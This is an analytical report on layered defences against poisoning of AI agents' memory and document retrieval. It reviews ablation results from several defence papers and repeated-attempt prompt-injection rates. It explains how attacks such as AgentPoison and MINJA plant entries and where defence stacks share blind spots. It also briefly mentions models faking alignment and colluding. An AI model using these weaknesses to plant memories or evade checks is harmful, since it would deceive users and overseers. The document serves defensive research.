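The error from assuming independence is much larger when hard cases are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A version fails on 0.58% of inputs, so independence predicts that two versions both fail on 0.0034%. Both actually fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Designers could similarly underestimate joint misses in a stack that does well on common attacks.

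An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Littlewood and colleagues also describe, supports the theory and shows that diversity can still improve reliability. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. But groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. The groups varied widely, and some did considerably worse than some single versions. So even though stacks usually help, a designer still has to measure the particular stack.

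Using different methods can reduce joint misses more than using separate teams. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the attacks that are hard for one pass in the example are easy for the other, and vice versa, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% for both kinds of attack, below the 9% that independence predicts.

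It can make sense to choose weaker passes. If one pass misses 10% of one half and 60% of the other, and a second pass does the reverse, each misses 35% on average, but their joint miss rate is only 6%. That is less than half the rate of the two better passes with matching patterns. Picking the two passes with the best separate results may therefore produce a worse stack. But Littlewood and colleagues warned in 2001 that they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, so anyone relying on it has to measure it.

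Improving each pass can also make the passes more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Teams that tune every pass on the same published attacks could face the same trade-off.

### Matching passes to kinds of attack

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these models to intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of an attack. They argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks as well as accidents, because the defender doesn't know what new attack will come next, even if the attacker may. They concede that the situation changes after a successful attack, because intruders may then exploit the weakness intensively until someone fixes it.

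They distinguish three ways of seeking diversity, with different best possible results. Separation keeps a single cause from disabling several defences, for instance by running them on different machines. At best, the defences then miss attacks independently of one another. Forced diversity requires different methods in the hope that their weaknesses will differ. Tailored diversity selects each defence for its strength against the attacks that the others tend to miss, and in theory it could bring the joint miss rate to zero. A memory defence with one pass per failure mode is meant to provide tailored diversity, so its designers need to know how each pass performs on each kind of attack.

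Littlewood and Strigini accordingly recommend measuring detectors by type of attack and then adding up the results:

joint miss = sum over types of (share of attacks of that type × joint miss rate within the type).

Within a type, multiplying the two passes' miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate if at least one pass is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. If both passes find some of those attacks harder than others, the product may underestimate the joint rate. In either case, the joint rate is never higher than the better pass's own miss rate.

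The following rates are invented. The stack has a filter for suspicious wording and a check that compares new entries with older ones. The test set is 45% commands, 45% false facts and 10% fake records of past successes.

| Kind of attack | Filter misses | Comparison misses | Both miss, if independent within the kind | Most that both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 10% | 80% | 8% | 10% |
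| Plausible false facts | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Invented past successes | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Whole test set | 54% | 54% | 20% | 23% |

Across the whole test set, each of the two passes misses 54% of attacks, and both miss 20%, well below the 29% that independence would predict. But an attacker who can write any of these entries would choose an invented past success, which gets through 81% of the time. The 20% figure depends on the experimenter's decision to make such attacks a tenth of the test set. With half as many of them, and the rest split evenly between the other kinds, it would fall to about 16% without any change in the defence.

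As Littlewood and Strigini note, attackers control the mix of attacks. An average over a fixed set describes attackers who don't adjust to the defence, such as companies that all use the same tool to plant promotional entries. An attacker who knows the defence gets the maximum,

worst case = the highest joint miss rate of any kind of attack,

and even this maximum covers only the kinds that the experimenter thought to include. It also assumes that the attacker picks from existing attacks, whereas one who designs a new attack against the whole stack may do better still.

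### Failure modes that several defences share

The row of invented past successes illustrates a failure mode that both passes share. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared failure modes among techniques that aim to keep AI systems from causing harm. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

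A small group of hard attacks can raise the joint miss rate far above the figure calculated by assuming independence. Suppose that each of ten passes misses 90% of the hardest 5% of attacks and just under 6% of the rest, for an average of 10%. Even if the passes are independent for any given attack, all ten miss about 1.7% of attacks, nearly all of them hard ones. If every pass always missed the hardest 5%, adding more passes of the same sort could not bring the joint miss rate below 5%.

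Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as when a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another model's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. These three share nearly all their failure modes. For example, all three may fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. By contrast, Dung and Mai consider two other techniques largely complementary: having models debate each other in front of a human judge, and finding and adjusting a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both may still fail if a model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

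Dung and Mai base the comparison on reasoning from the literature and call it exploratory. Some entries are debatable. Their table marks iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they warn of both in their discussion. The table also doesn't show how strongly failures correlate when two techniques share a failure mode. Both techniques might fail 5% of the time under the same condition, or 95% of the time, and the table would look the same. A designer of a memory defence can use such a table to choose which kinds of attack to test first, but has to run the tests to find the joint miss rate.

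### When spreading the effort is the best choice

A designer with limited time can build one thorough pass or several modest ones. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) works out when it is best to spread a defence budget. It describes a system as a network of states that an attacker can bring about, connected by steps. Spending on a step raises the attacker's cost of taking it, but by less if the step has a large attack surface, meaning it is hard to defend. The attacker sees how the defender has spent the budget, chooses a path and collects a reward at each valuable state on the way. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's ratio of reward to cost.

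If only one state is valuable, the best defence is a single perimeter. The defender finds the sets of steps that every path to the target must cross, picks the set with the smallest total attack surface, and spends the whole budget there.

Suppose a memory attacker profits only when the agent acts on a planted entry. The attacker can use any of four write channels, but the entry must pass through a single retrieval step, and the four channels and the retrieval step are all equally hard to defend. Spending a budget of 12 units on retrieval makes every attack cost 12, while spreading it evenly across the write channels makes each attack cost 3. Spending half on retrieval and half across the channels makes each attack cost 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, so adding a second layer here gives a weaker defence than spending the whole budget on retrieval.

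Spreading the defence budget becomes optimal when the attacker also profits along the way. Barth and colleagues give the example of a web server in front of a database, both worth breaking into. If the defender spends half the budget on each, the attacker's reward only equals the cost of the attack. If the defender protects only the database, the attacker can take the server at no cost. If the defender protects only the server, the attacker goes on to the database and gets back five times the cost. The equivalent for a memory stack would be a planted entry that does harm as soon as the agent stores it, for example because staff read the shared memory directly.

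This model doesn't settle the choice for memory defences, because it treats the effect of spending as known. A designer may discover a gap in the retrieval check only after an attack, which is a good reason to have a second barrier. Barth and colleagues partly address this by showing that a defender who doesn't know the weak points at first can, over many attacks, do almost as well as one with the best fixed plan, by gradually moving spending towards the steps that attackers use. This requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can see which path each attack took. In memory poisoning, the path is hard to see when weeks separate the planted text from the harm.

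### Repeated attempts

A low joint miss rate protects against one attempt. An outsider who can send one email can usually send fifty, and needs only one of them to work. If each attempt gets through with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Two independent passes that each miss 20% of attacks have a joint miss rate of 4%, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of getting at least one past both. Keeping that chance below 5% would take a joint miss rate of about 0.1% per attempt, which requires five fully independent passes that each miss 20%.

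In tests of prompt injection, protection also weakens with repeated attempts, but more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks against Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

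Prompt injection succeeds less often against newer models, but repeated attempts still multiply the success rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rate for the best model from another company was 16.5% within 15 attempts. These tests covered injection, not planted memories, so they illustrate the effect of repetition but do not give a rate for any memory defence.

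Variation in difficulty probably explains much of the slower pace. Suppose an attacker has an 8% chance of success per attempt in half of the situations and no chance in the other half, for an average of 4%. After 50 attempts in each situation, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first half and never in the second. The overall success rate is therefore 49%, instead of the 87% it would be if every situation gave a 4% chance per attempt. This difference helps the defender little if the attacker can tell which situations are vulnerable.

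Independence can also fail in the other direction. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed sooner than the formula predicts. An attacker who resends the same text will gain nothing if the pass always gives that text the same verdict, so a designer should estimate the rate from varied attempts. Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker, if someone looks at the blocked entries.

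### False positives add up as well

Adding passes to withstand repeated attempts makes the stack block more harmless entries. If any one of three passes can block an entry, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless entries, the stack wrongly blocks between 2% and 6% of them. The rate is 2% if all three passes block the same harmless entries, 5.9% (1 − 0.98³) if their mistakes are independent, and 6% if they make their mistakes on different entries. With five such passes, the maximum is 10%.

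A designer wants passes to miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless entries. These aims may conflict, because passes that look for different warning signs will often flag different harmless entries too. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms among the drawbacks that limit how many detectors a defender can usefully combine.

Measuring safeguards separately can also underestimate how many harmless prompts they refuse together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaks. They had set four of them to each block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless text. They predicted from the safeguards' separate results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran the safeguards together.

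## What happened when passes were removed or added one at a time

The SENTINEL ablation used a single attack, and one layer provided all the protection against it. Other ablations, of defences for agent memory and for document retrieval, use more attacks or more configurations. In several of them, one pass again provides most of the protection, but some show passes that overlap or depend on each other.

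### Passes with nothing left to stop

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) added three passes in sequence to a memory engine for agents. The engine keeps suspicious entries, but a classifier can attach a signed label such as "poison likely" to them. The stored-label pass uses these labels when the engine selects entries for a question. Lure detection checks the candidates for text written to match the question. If a selected entry looks suspect, withholding keeps it out of the model's context.

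The attack was PoisonedRAG, a published attack on systems that look up documents before answering. It supplied 100 factual questions, each with five planted passages written to produce a particular wrong answer. Saidi put the planted passages into the agent's memory with about 100 ordinary passages per question. The engine then selected five entries for the model to read.

| Passes switched on | Questions with poison among the selected entries | Attack success rate | Correct answers, clean memory | Correct answers, poisoned memory |
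|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 100 | 53 of 97 | 71% | 40% |
| Stored labels | 0 of 100 | 0 of 96 | 68% | 65% |
| Stored labels and lure detection | 0 of 100 | 0 of 97 | 68% | 71% |
| All three | 0 of 100 | 1 of 97 | 69% | 69% |

The attack success rate excludes questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer even with clean memory. Planted passages were among the candidates for all 100 questions, so the attack always reached the passes. Under attack, switching on the stored labels corrected 26 answers and made one correct answer wrong. With clean memory, it corrected four answers and made seven wrong, a difference too small to establish that the labels reduce accuracy.

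The model received identical prompts with and without lure detection in all 200 runs, half with clean memory and half with poisoned memory. Even so, the share of correct answers under attack was 65% without lure detection and 71% with it. This six-point difference must therefore come from random variation in the model's answers or in the judging. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures could have credited lure detection with the improvement.

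The stored labels kept every planted passage out of the selection, so withholding was never used. Saidi concludes that the stored labels were sufficient in this test and does not claim that the later passes were effective.

The experiment does not show whether lure detection or withholding would help if the labels failed, since neither ran without them. The labels could well fail against a different attack. Saidi tuned the classifier on the same 100 questions, and it labels entries as likely poison when several from one session share an unusual opening that resembles a question, so a single planted passage would not trigger it. Even in this test, the classifier labelled the first of each five passages only after related ones arrived, so the attack would have been unlabelled for any question asked before then.

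### A perfect pass can hide weak ones

The stack that Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, tested screens entries before the agent stores them. It rejects an entry if any of three passes objects:

- A watermark check rejects entries without a statistical pattern that the defender's software adds to legitimate text.
- A probe check compares the entry with 16 sample queries and flags it if the average similarity is too high.
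- The MEMSAD detector compares the entry with recent user queries and flags it if it matches them much more closely than harmless entries do.

Gowda tested the passes on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries with three attacks: AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM, which plants entries through a single interaction. The table shows the share of planted entries that each pass caught on its own.

| Pass | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
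|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe check | 100% | 7% | 60% |
| MEMSAD detector | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gowda refers to an ablation that removes one pass at a time, but the published tables instead give results for passes run alone. The watermark check caught every planted entry on its own, so the full stack's result would still have been perfect even if the other two passes had caught nothing.

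These results also imply that, without the watermark check, the other two passes would together catch 40–47% of the MINJA entries and 60–80% of the InjecMEM entries, depending on how many entries both passes catch. The probe check would still stop AgentPoison.

The watermark check could fail in practice because MINJA gets the agent itself to save the planted entry. If the defender's software marks everything the agent saves, it will mark the planted entry as legitimate. Gowda acknowledges this weakness and attributes the stack's perfect result on MINJA to the MEMSAD detector. That explanation doesn't fit the table, where the detector caught 40% of the MINJA entries and the watermark check caught all of them. The detector caught 80–100% in other tests, which used different sets of planted entries or different calibration, so its contribution is uncertain.

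The probe check and the detector partly complement each other. The probe check catches AgentPoison, which the detector misses completely, while the detector catches far more of MINJA. But if the defender calibrates the detector with queries that contain AgentPoison's trigger, the phrase that activates the attack, the detector also catches every AgentPoison entry, making the two passes redundant against that attack. To calibrate it this way, the defender needs to know the trigger or have realistic examples of it.

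A further experiment by Gowda shows the effect of a stricter detector. It approximates a "composite" defence by lowering the MEMSAD detector's threshold, without adding another pass. In the simulation, 20 agents share a memory containing five planted entries. The poison eventually reaches every agent with no defence or with MEMSAD at its usual threshold, but reaches none with the lower threshold. In a separate test on a smaller memory, the lower threshold flagged 10% of harmless entries, compared with none at the usual setting.

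### Checks at several stages

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share memories. They placed gates at four stages: when an agent writes an entry, when it retrieves one, when the system promotes an entry from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. The gates share a record of each entry's risk, source and trust. An entry's trust rises or falls with the outcomes of the tasks in which agents used it.

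The main experiments used eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, over three rounds of communication. Xiong and colleagues report two measures. Task success is the share of tasks with enough correct outputs. Retrieval damage is the share of honest agents' final outputs that failed after the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry. Neither shows whether the attacker's intended outcome occurred, so neither is an attack success rate.

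In one ablation, Xiong and colleagues removed each of the four gates in turn. They used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long user histories, and an attack that plants misleading records of past experience. With all four gates, task success was 73.6% and retrieval damage was 0.9%. Removing the promotion gate did the most harm, lowering task success to 60.0% and raising retrieval damage to 14.5%. The other removals caused smaller losses. Xiong and colleagues suggest that promotion matters because an entry in shared memory can reach many agents.

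A second ablation compared the full guard with a version that acted only at retrieval. Both used the same risk scores, source records and rules for updating trust. Two other versions kept all four gates but removed some of the feedback about task outcomes. The tasks came from a simplified version of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps, and the attack was AgentPoison. The results, from a Gemma model, are averages over four patterns of communication between the agents.

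| Configuration | Task success | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full guard | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All gates, no updates to entries' usefulness scores | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All gates, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Xiong and colleagues take the first two rows as support for intervening throughout an entry's life. The full guard did much better than the retrieval gate alone, which had the same information. But they didn't run the write, promotion or reuse gate on its own, so the comparison doesn't show whether all three were needed for the improvement.

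The last two rows show how much the gates depend on feedback. Without feedback on correct answers, the four gates together did only slightly better than the retrieval gate did with full feedback. This feedback came from the benchmark's reference answers, which a deployed system would not usually have. The gate-by-gate ablation doesn't show this dependence because the feedback stayed on throughout.

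The main results also show that more checkpoints do not always give more protection. On InjectAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tools, retrieval damage with the Gemma model was 84.4% without a defence and 56.1% with MAPLE-Guard. PIGuard, a single filter that screened retrieved memories in these tests, reduced it to 32.3%.

Xiong and colleagues also combined PIGuard with MAPLE-Guard on two benchmarks, so their results cover neither defence, each one alone, and both together. One of the benchmarks, CSQA, is a set of commonsense questions, and the attack used on it was prompt injection.

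| Defence, Gemma model | CSQA task success | LongMemEval task success | CSQA retrieval damage | LongMemEval retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 38.2% | 28.7% | 67.8% |
| PIGuard | 78.5% | 55.4% | 22.5% | 4.1% |
| MAPLE-Guard | 78.7% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 0.7% |
| Both | 83.3% | 69.6% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

On CSQA, PIGuard alone reduced retrieval damage by 6.2 percentage points and MAPLE-Guard by 6.9. Together they reduced it by 10.4 points, less than the sum of 13.1, which suggests that they prevented some of the same failures.

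The opposite happened with task success on LongMemEval, where PIGuard alone added 17.2 points and MAPLE-Guard alone added 4.1, but the two together added 31.4. This may be because a task counts as successful only when enough outputs are correct. If each defence corrects a different agent's answer, the task may succeed only when both are used.

The combination was not best on every measure, as MAPLE-Guard alone allowed less retrieval damage on LongMemEval. Xiong and colleagues also caution that they lack paired estimates of uncertainty. Adding MAPLE-Guard to PIGuard raised task success on CSQA by 4.8 points, less than the 6.6-point standard deviation in PIGuard's results across communication patterns. The 14.2-point gain on LongMemEval is more convincing.

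### Success rates and harm

All these ablations count failures or successes, but some failures do much more harm than others. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measure the harm from a poisoned memory by running the same task with clean and edited memory. Their measure, counterfactual memory regret, is

CMR = average of (loss with edited memory − loss with clean memory),

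where the loss is the share of the task's requirements that the agent fails to meet. If an agent misses one of four requirements with clean memory and three of four with edited memory, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The MemHarm attack starts with a fixed set of small, plausible edits to a memory, tries them on copies of the agent, and selects the one that does the most harm. Compared with choosing an edit at random, selecting by attack success raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but increased harm by only 0.013, while selecting by harm increased harm by 0.100.

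An ablation that measures only the attack success rate could overstate the value of a pass that stops mostly minor attacks. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a defence. Thirty of them cause a loss of 0.1 each, and the other ten cause a loss of 1 each. If a pass stops all 30 minor attacks, the attack success rate falls by three quarters, from 40% to 10%, but the average loss per attack falls by less than a quarter, from 0.13 to 0.10.

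Measured attack success can also include ordinary variation in an agent's performance. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent completes a task with clean memory but fails with edited memory. By this count, MINJA had a success rate of 13.6% with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with tools. Its CMR was −0.097, with a 95% interval that included zero, so there was no evidence that it made the agent worse on average. The success rate leaves out cases where the agent failed with clean memory and succeeded with edited memory. Some changes in either direction could be due to chance, like the difference between identical prompts in Saidi's test.

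Zou and colleagues tested what caused the harm by removing details from memory. Removing the false detail that MemHarm had selected lowered CMR by 0.34, while removing a comparable but irrelevant detail lowered it by 0.02. The second removal controls for the effect of changing the memory at all. A defence ablation could include a similar control by replacing a pass with one that blocks the same number of entries at random. If the result stayed the same, the benefit would have come from storing or retrieving fewer entries, regardless of what the pass was designed to detect.

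The memory format can also protect against poisoning before any pass is switched on. MemHarm's edits were selected for a memory searched by vector similarity. They still did substantial harm in summaries and reflections, but less in profiles and graphs with a fixed structure. Gowda found a similar effect with Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to rewrite entries before storing them. AgentPoison's planted entries were retrieved for every targeted query from a plain vector store and for none from Mem0. A pass that seems essential in one memory system may therefore add little protection in another, even against the same attack.

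### Ablations in document retrieval

An attacker who adds passages to a document collection can similarly steer the answers of a model that searches it. But documents do not normally come from the agent's own experience, so results on defences for document retrieval carry over only partly to agent memory.

In the ablation of RAGuard, one layer alone reduced attack success to zero. As with Saidi's stored labels, this left no successful attacks for the other layers to prevent. Those layers might be useful against other attacks, but this test could not show that.

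A whole stack of defences can also provide no protection, or make results worse. In an intrusion-detection study, one component determined the result, and scores were slightly lower with the defences than without them. An ablation of such a stack can identify which component matters, but the combination provides no overall protection.

In a factorial ablation on LightRAG, a retrieval system that organises document content as a graph, the benefits of two layers overlapped. The retrieval layer added 0.435 on its own but 0.148 when the generation layer was already on, a loss of about two thirds of its benefit. The generation layer's benefit must also have been 0.287 smaller beside the retrieval layer than alone, because the total improvement is the same whichever layer is added first.

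The retrieval layer's measured contribution would therefore be 0.435 in a solo run and 0.148 in a leave-one-out ablation. Both figures are correct, since the first is the benefit of adding the layer to an undefended system and the second is the loss from removing it from the pair.

### Why two weak layers can be strong together

TRIS, a retrieval defence from September 2026, has the opposite pattern. Its designers claim that its layers address distinct failure modes. These are the figures for a white-box attack, in which the attacker can inspect the system:

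| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | Reduction from no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 74% | – |
| One layer alone | 57% | 17 points |
| The other layer alone | about 71% | 3 points |
| Both | 27.8% | about 46 points |

Distinct failure modes alone do not explain why the two layers together reduced the attack success rate to 27.8%. Separately, the layers reduced it by 17 and 3 points. If they stopped entirely different attacks, together they would reduce it by 20 points, to about 54%, and any overlap would leave it higher. Many attacks must therefore have succeeded against each layer alone but failed against the two together.

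This can happen when an attack consists of several passages. Suppose an attacker plants five passages for a question, and any one of them is enough to produce the wrong answer. One layer removes three, and the other removes the remaining two. The attack succeeds against each layer alone but fails against both together. If each layer is tested alone, the count of successful attacks shows no benefit, even though the layer removed some of the passages.

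A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that 74% of questions are open to the attack, that each has five planted passages, and that any survivor is enough. Assume also that a layer is equally likely to remove each passage. For a layer that removes a passage with probability a, the attack success rate is

74% × (1 − a⁵).

The 57% attack success rate for one layer implies that it removes about 75% of the passages. The 71% rate for the other implies that it removes about 53%, which is substantial even though it lowers attack success by only 3 points.

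If the layers miss passages independently, both miss about 12% of them (0.255 × 0.473), and the formula gives an attack success rate of about 35% for the pair. Independent misses would therefore account for most of the drop from 54% to the reported 27.8%. Reaching 27.8% would require a joint miss rate of about 9%, so the layers would need only a slight tendency to miss different passages.

The calculation doesn't show that TRIS worked this way. The attack may have used a different number of passages, or needed more than one to get through. One layer may also have made the other more effective. For example, a layer that compares the passages with one another could fail while most of them are planted, but succeed once an earlier layer has removed some of the planted ones. The attack success rates fit either explanation, and a count of the passages each layer removed would help distinguish them.

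These figures therefore don't prove that the layers have distinct failure modes, but they do show that the two layers depend on each other for much of their effect. Removing the layer that reduced attack success by only 3 points on its own would raise attack success from 27.8% to 57%, an increase of about 29 points. Removing the other would raise it to 71%, an increase of about 43 points. Either removal would eliminate most of the protection, though the system would still do slightly or moderately better than with no defence.

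### Four patterns in the results

We can sort the results by comparing the reduction in attack success that two passes achieve together, g₁₂, with the reductions they achieve alone, g₁ and g₂. The same comparison works for other measures, such as retrieval damage or task success.

| Pattern | What the results look like | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant pass | g₁₂ is about equal to g₁ | Stored labels in MutMem; the watermark check in MEMSAD |
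| Overlap | g₁₂ is less than g₁ + g₂ | The two layers on LightRAG; PIGuard and MAPLE-Guard on CSQA retrieval damage |
| Mutual dependence | g₁₂ is greater than g₁ + g₂ | TRIS; PIGuard and MAPLE-Guard on LongMemEval task success |
| Complementary coverage | g₁₂ equals g₁ + g₂, and each pass stops different attacks | Partly, the probe check and MEMSAD detector |

A dominant pass is an extreme case of overlap if the other passes would have stopped some attacks on their own. If they would have stopped none, they are ineffective in that test. MutMem's cumulative design doesn't separate these cases, but in MEMSAD's solo runs the other passes did catch some of the same entries as the watermark check.

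Complementary coverage has the weakest support of the four, although designers often claim it. The probe check and the detector in MEMSAD have different strengths across attacks, but Gowda gives no result for that pair alone. Against InjecMEM, the probe check has a catch rate of 60% and the detector 20%, and the overlap could be anything from none to everything the detector catches.

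## What it proves that an ablated defence still beats no defence

An ablation doesn't necessarily show that layers complement each other, though designers often treat it as proof that they do. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tests a content filter, guardrails and a check on the agent's responses, and concludes that no mechanism is good enough alone, "validating our multilayered approach". The filter reduced attack success by 78% for the simplest attacks and 42% for sophisticated ones, and the guardrails reduced it by 62–67%. The response check stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed the first two layers, so it adds protection. But the figures for the filter and the guardrails don't show whether the filter stops anything that the guardrails would miss.

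A leave-one-out result proves even less if it shows only that the stack still beats no defence after any one pass is removed. Suppose any pass can block an entry on its own and at least two passes each stop some attacks. Removing one pass then leaves at least one that works, so the attack success rate stays below the no-defence baseline, even if the two passes stop exactly the same attacks. A stack fails this test only if at most one of its passes stops anything, as happened when SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard provided all the protection against FARMA.

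### Three stacks that pass the same test

This example compares three hypothetical stacks, each with three passes. The test contains equal numbers of commands, false facts and invented past successes, and every attack succeeds when there is no defence.

- In the specialised stack, each pass stops 90% of one kind of attack and nothing else.
- In the identical stack, all three passes stop the same 60% of attacks.
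- In the lopsided stack, one strong pass stops 90% of all attacks. The two weak passes stop the same 20%, all of which the strong pass also stops.

| Attack success rate | Specialised | Identical | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full stack | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| One pass removed | 40% | 40% | 10% without a weak pass, 80% without the strong one |
| One pass alone | 70% | 40% | 10% for the strong pass, 80% for a weak one |

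All three stacks beat no defence whichever pass the experimenter removes, but only the specialised stack has complementary coverage. With one pass removed, 40% of attacks on it succeed, which is the average of 10%, 10% and 100% for the three types of attack. The average is no higher because two thirds of the test attacks still face a working pass. If the pass against false facts stops working, every false fact gets through, and an attacker who knows this will send only false facts.

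The stack of identical passes can lose any two without letting more attacks through, but its second and third passes never stop an attack that the first one missed. In the lopsided stack, the weak passes add nothing while the strong one works and stop very few attacks if it fails.

### Comparing solo gain with removal loss

Solo runs distinguish these cases. Call the improvement from switching on one pass by itself its solo gain, and the damage from taking it out of the full stack its removal loss:

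solo gain = A(∅) − A(pass i alone)

removal loss = A(F without pass i) − A(F).

When the set of attacks is fixed and any single pass can block an attack, the solo gain of pass i is the share of attacks it stops. Its removal loss is the share that only it stops. The difference is the share that both pass i and at least one other pass stop.

| Pass | Solo gain | Removal loss | Overlap with other passes |
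|---|---|---|---|
| Any pass, specialised stack | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Any pass, identical stack | 60 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| Strong pass, lopsided stack | 90 points | 70 points | 20 points |
| Weak pass, lopsided stack | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |

The pass has no overlap with the others if the gain and the loss are equal, and some overlap if the loss is smaller, as with the two layers on LightRAG.

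Two defences can overlap and both still be useful. If two independent passes each stop 80% of attacks, either one alone lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20%, a solo gain of 80 points. Removing one from the pair raises the rate from 4% to 20%, a removal loss of only 16 points, even though each pass stops 80% of the attacks that get past the other.

A leave-one-out ablation can also show the total overlap without solo runs, if the experimenter reports the full numbers. The stack's total improvement is the share of attacks that at least one pass stops, and the removal losses add up to the share that exactly one pass stops. The difference is the share that two or more passes stop, which is 0 points for the specialised stack, 60 for the identical one and 20 for the lopsided one. This calculation doesn't identify which passes overlap. The identical stack would have the same removal losses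 if only two passes stopped the 60% and the third did nothing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A weighted sum breaks the rule because a check may detect an attack without being able to block it alone. The main text of Gowda's paper describes a combined defence that gives a weight of 0.5 to the watermark check, 0.2 to a search for suspicious patterns and 0.3 to the probe check, and flags an entry if the total exceeds 0.5. Under this formula, no check could block anything alone, so every solo gain would be zero, even for the watermark check, which detected every planted entry. Without the watermark check, the total would be at most 0.5, so the combined defence would block nothing.

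That formula cannot have produced the published results. The pattern search detected 40% of the MINJA entries and the probe check 7%, so at most 47% of the entries could have triggered a second pass and exceeded the threshold. The reported 100% fits a rule that blocks an entry if any one pass flags it. The ablation can't be interpreted without knowing which rule the experiment used. With a weighted sum, the experimenter must also decide whether to lower the threshold after removing a pass, since the remaining weights add up to less.

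The comparison is unreliable for a cascade in which an early pass can accept entries. Suppose the first pass wrongly accepts 30 of 100 attacks and sends the other 70 to a second pass, which stops 80% of the attacks in either group. The cascade then stops 56 attacks. Without the first pass, the second would check all 100 and stop 80, so removing a pass would improve the defence. The measured benefit of the first pass alone also depends on how the experimenter treats the 70 doubtful entries it would have sent to the second. MemShield avoids these problems because its first pass can only block entries.

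The comparison also assumes that each attack succeeds or fails as a whole. This may not be true of an attack made up of several passages, which could be why removing each layer in TRIS reduced protection by more than that layer added on its own.

Agent memory adds a further difficulty, because each decision affects what the agent stores and retrieves later. Xiong and colleagues ran each version of MAPLE-Guard on the same tasks in the same order, but each run kept its own memory. These memories could diverge as the gates intervened, so the versions may have faced different attacks by the later tasks. Saidi avoided this in the MutMem ablation by keeping the stored memory and its labels unchanged while switching passes on and off. Another solution is to run every pass on the same entries and record all the verdicts without acting on them. If any single pass can block an entry, the experimenter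 can work out the result for every combination from this one record. The record would not capture later effects on the agent, so a full run is still needed.

### Attacks must reach every pass

An ablation measures a pass's effect only on attacks that reach it and would otherwise succeed. In Saidi's test, no attacks reached the withholding pass, so the ablation could not show whether that pass works. An experimenter can address this by testing the pass without the ones before it, or by reporting how many attacks reached each pass.

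*Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of defences for agents, describes the same problem at the baseline, where a standard AgentDojo attack fails against its undefended agent. A success rate of zero with a defence on would therefore show only that the defence had not made the agent more vulnerable to that attack. Benchmark attacks are fixed on release, so they can lose their value as tests when newer models learn to ignore them.

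Results should be reported separately for each kind of attack that works. *SMSR* (2026) presents a memory defence whose first component rejects entries without a valid cryptographic signature. This reduced the success of attacks with unsigned entries to 0%, but it could not stop attacks with validly signed ones. The second component repeatedly samples from the retrieved entries and combines the resulting verdicts. With one planted entry, it reduced the success of signed attacks from 93–100% to 37.8%. These separate results are much better evidence than an average that the components complement each other, because they show that the second reduces the success of attacks the first cannot stop.

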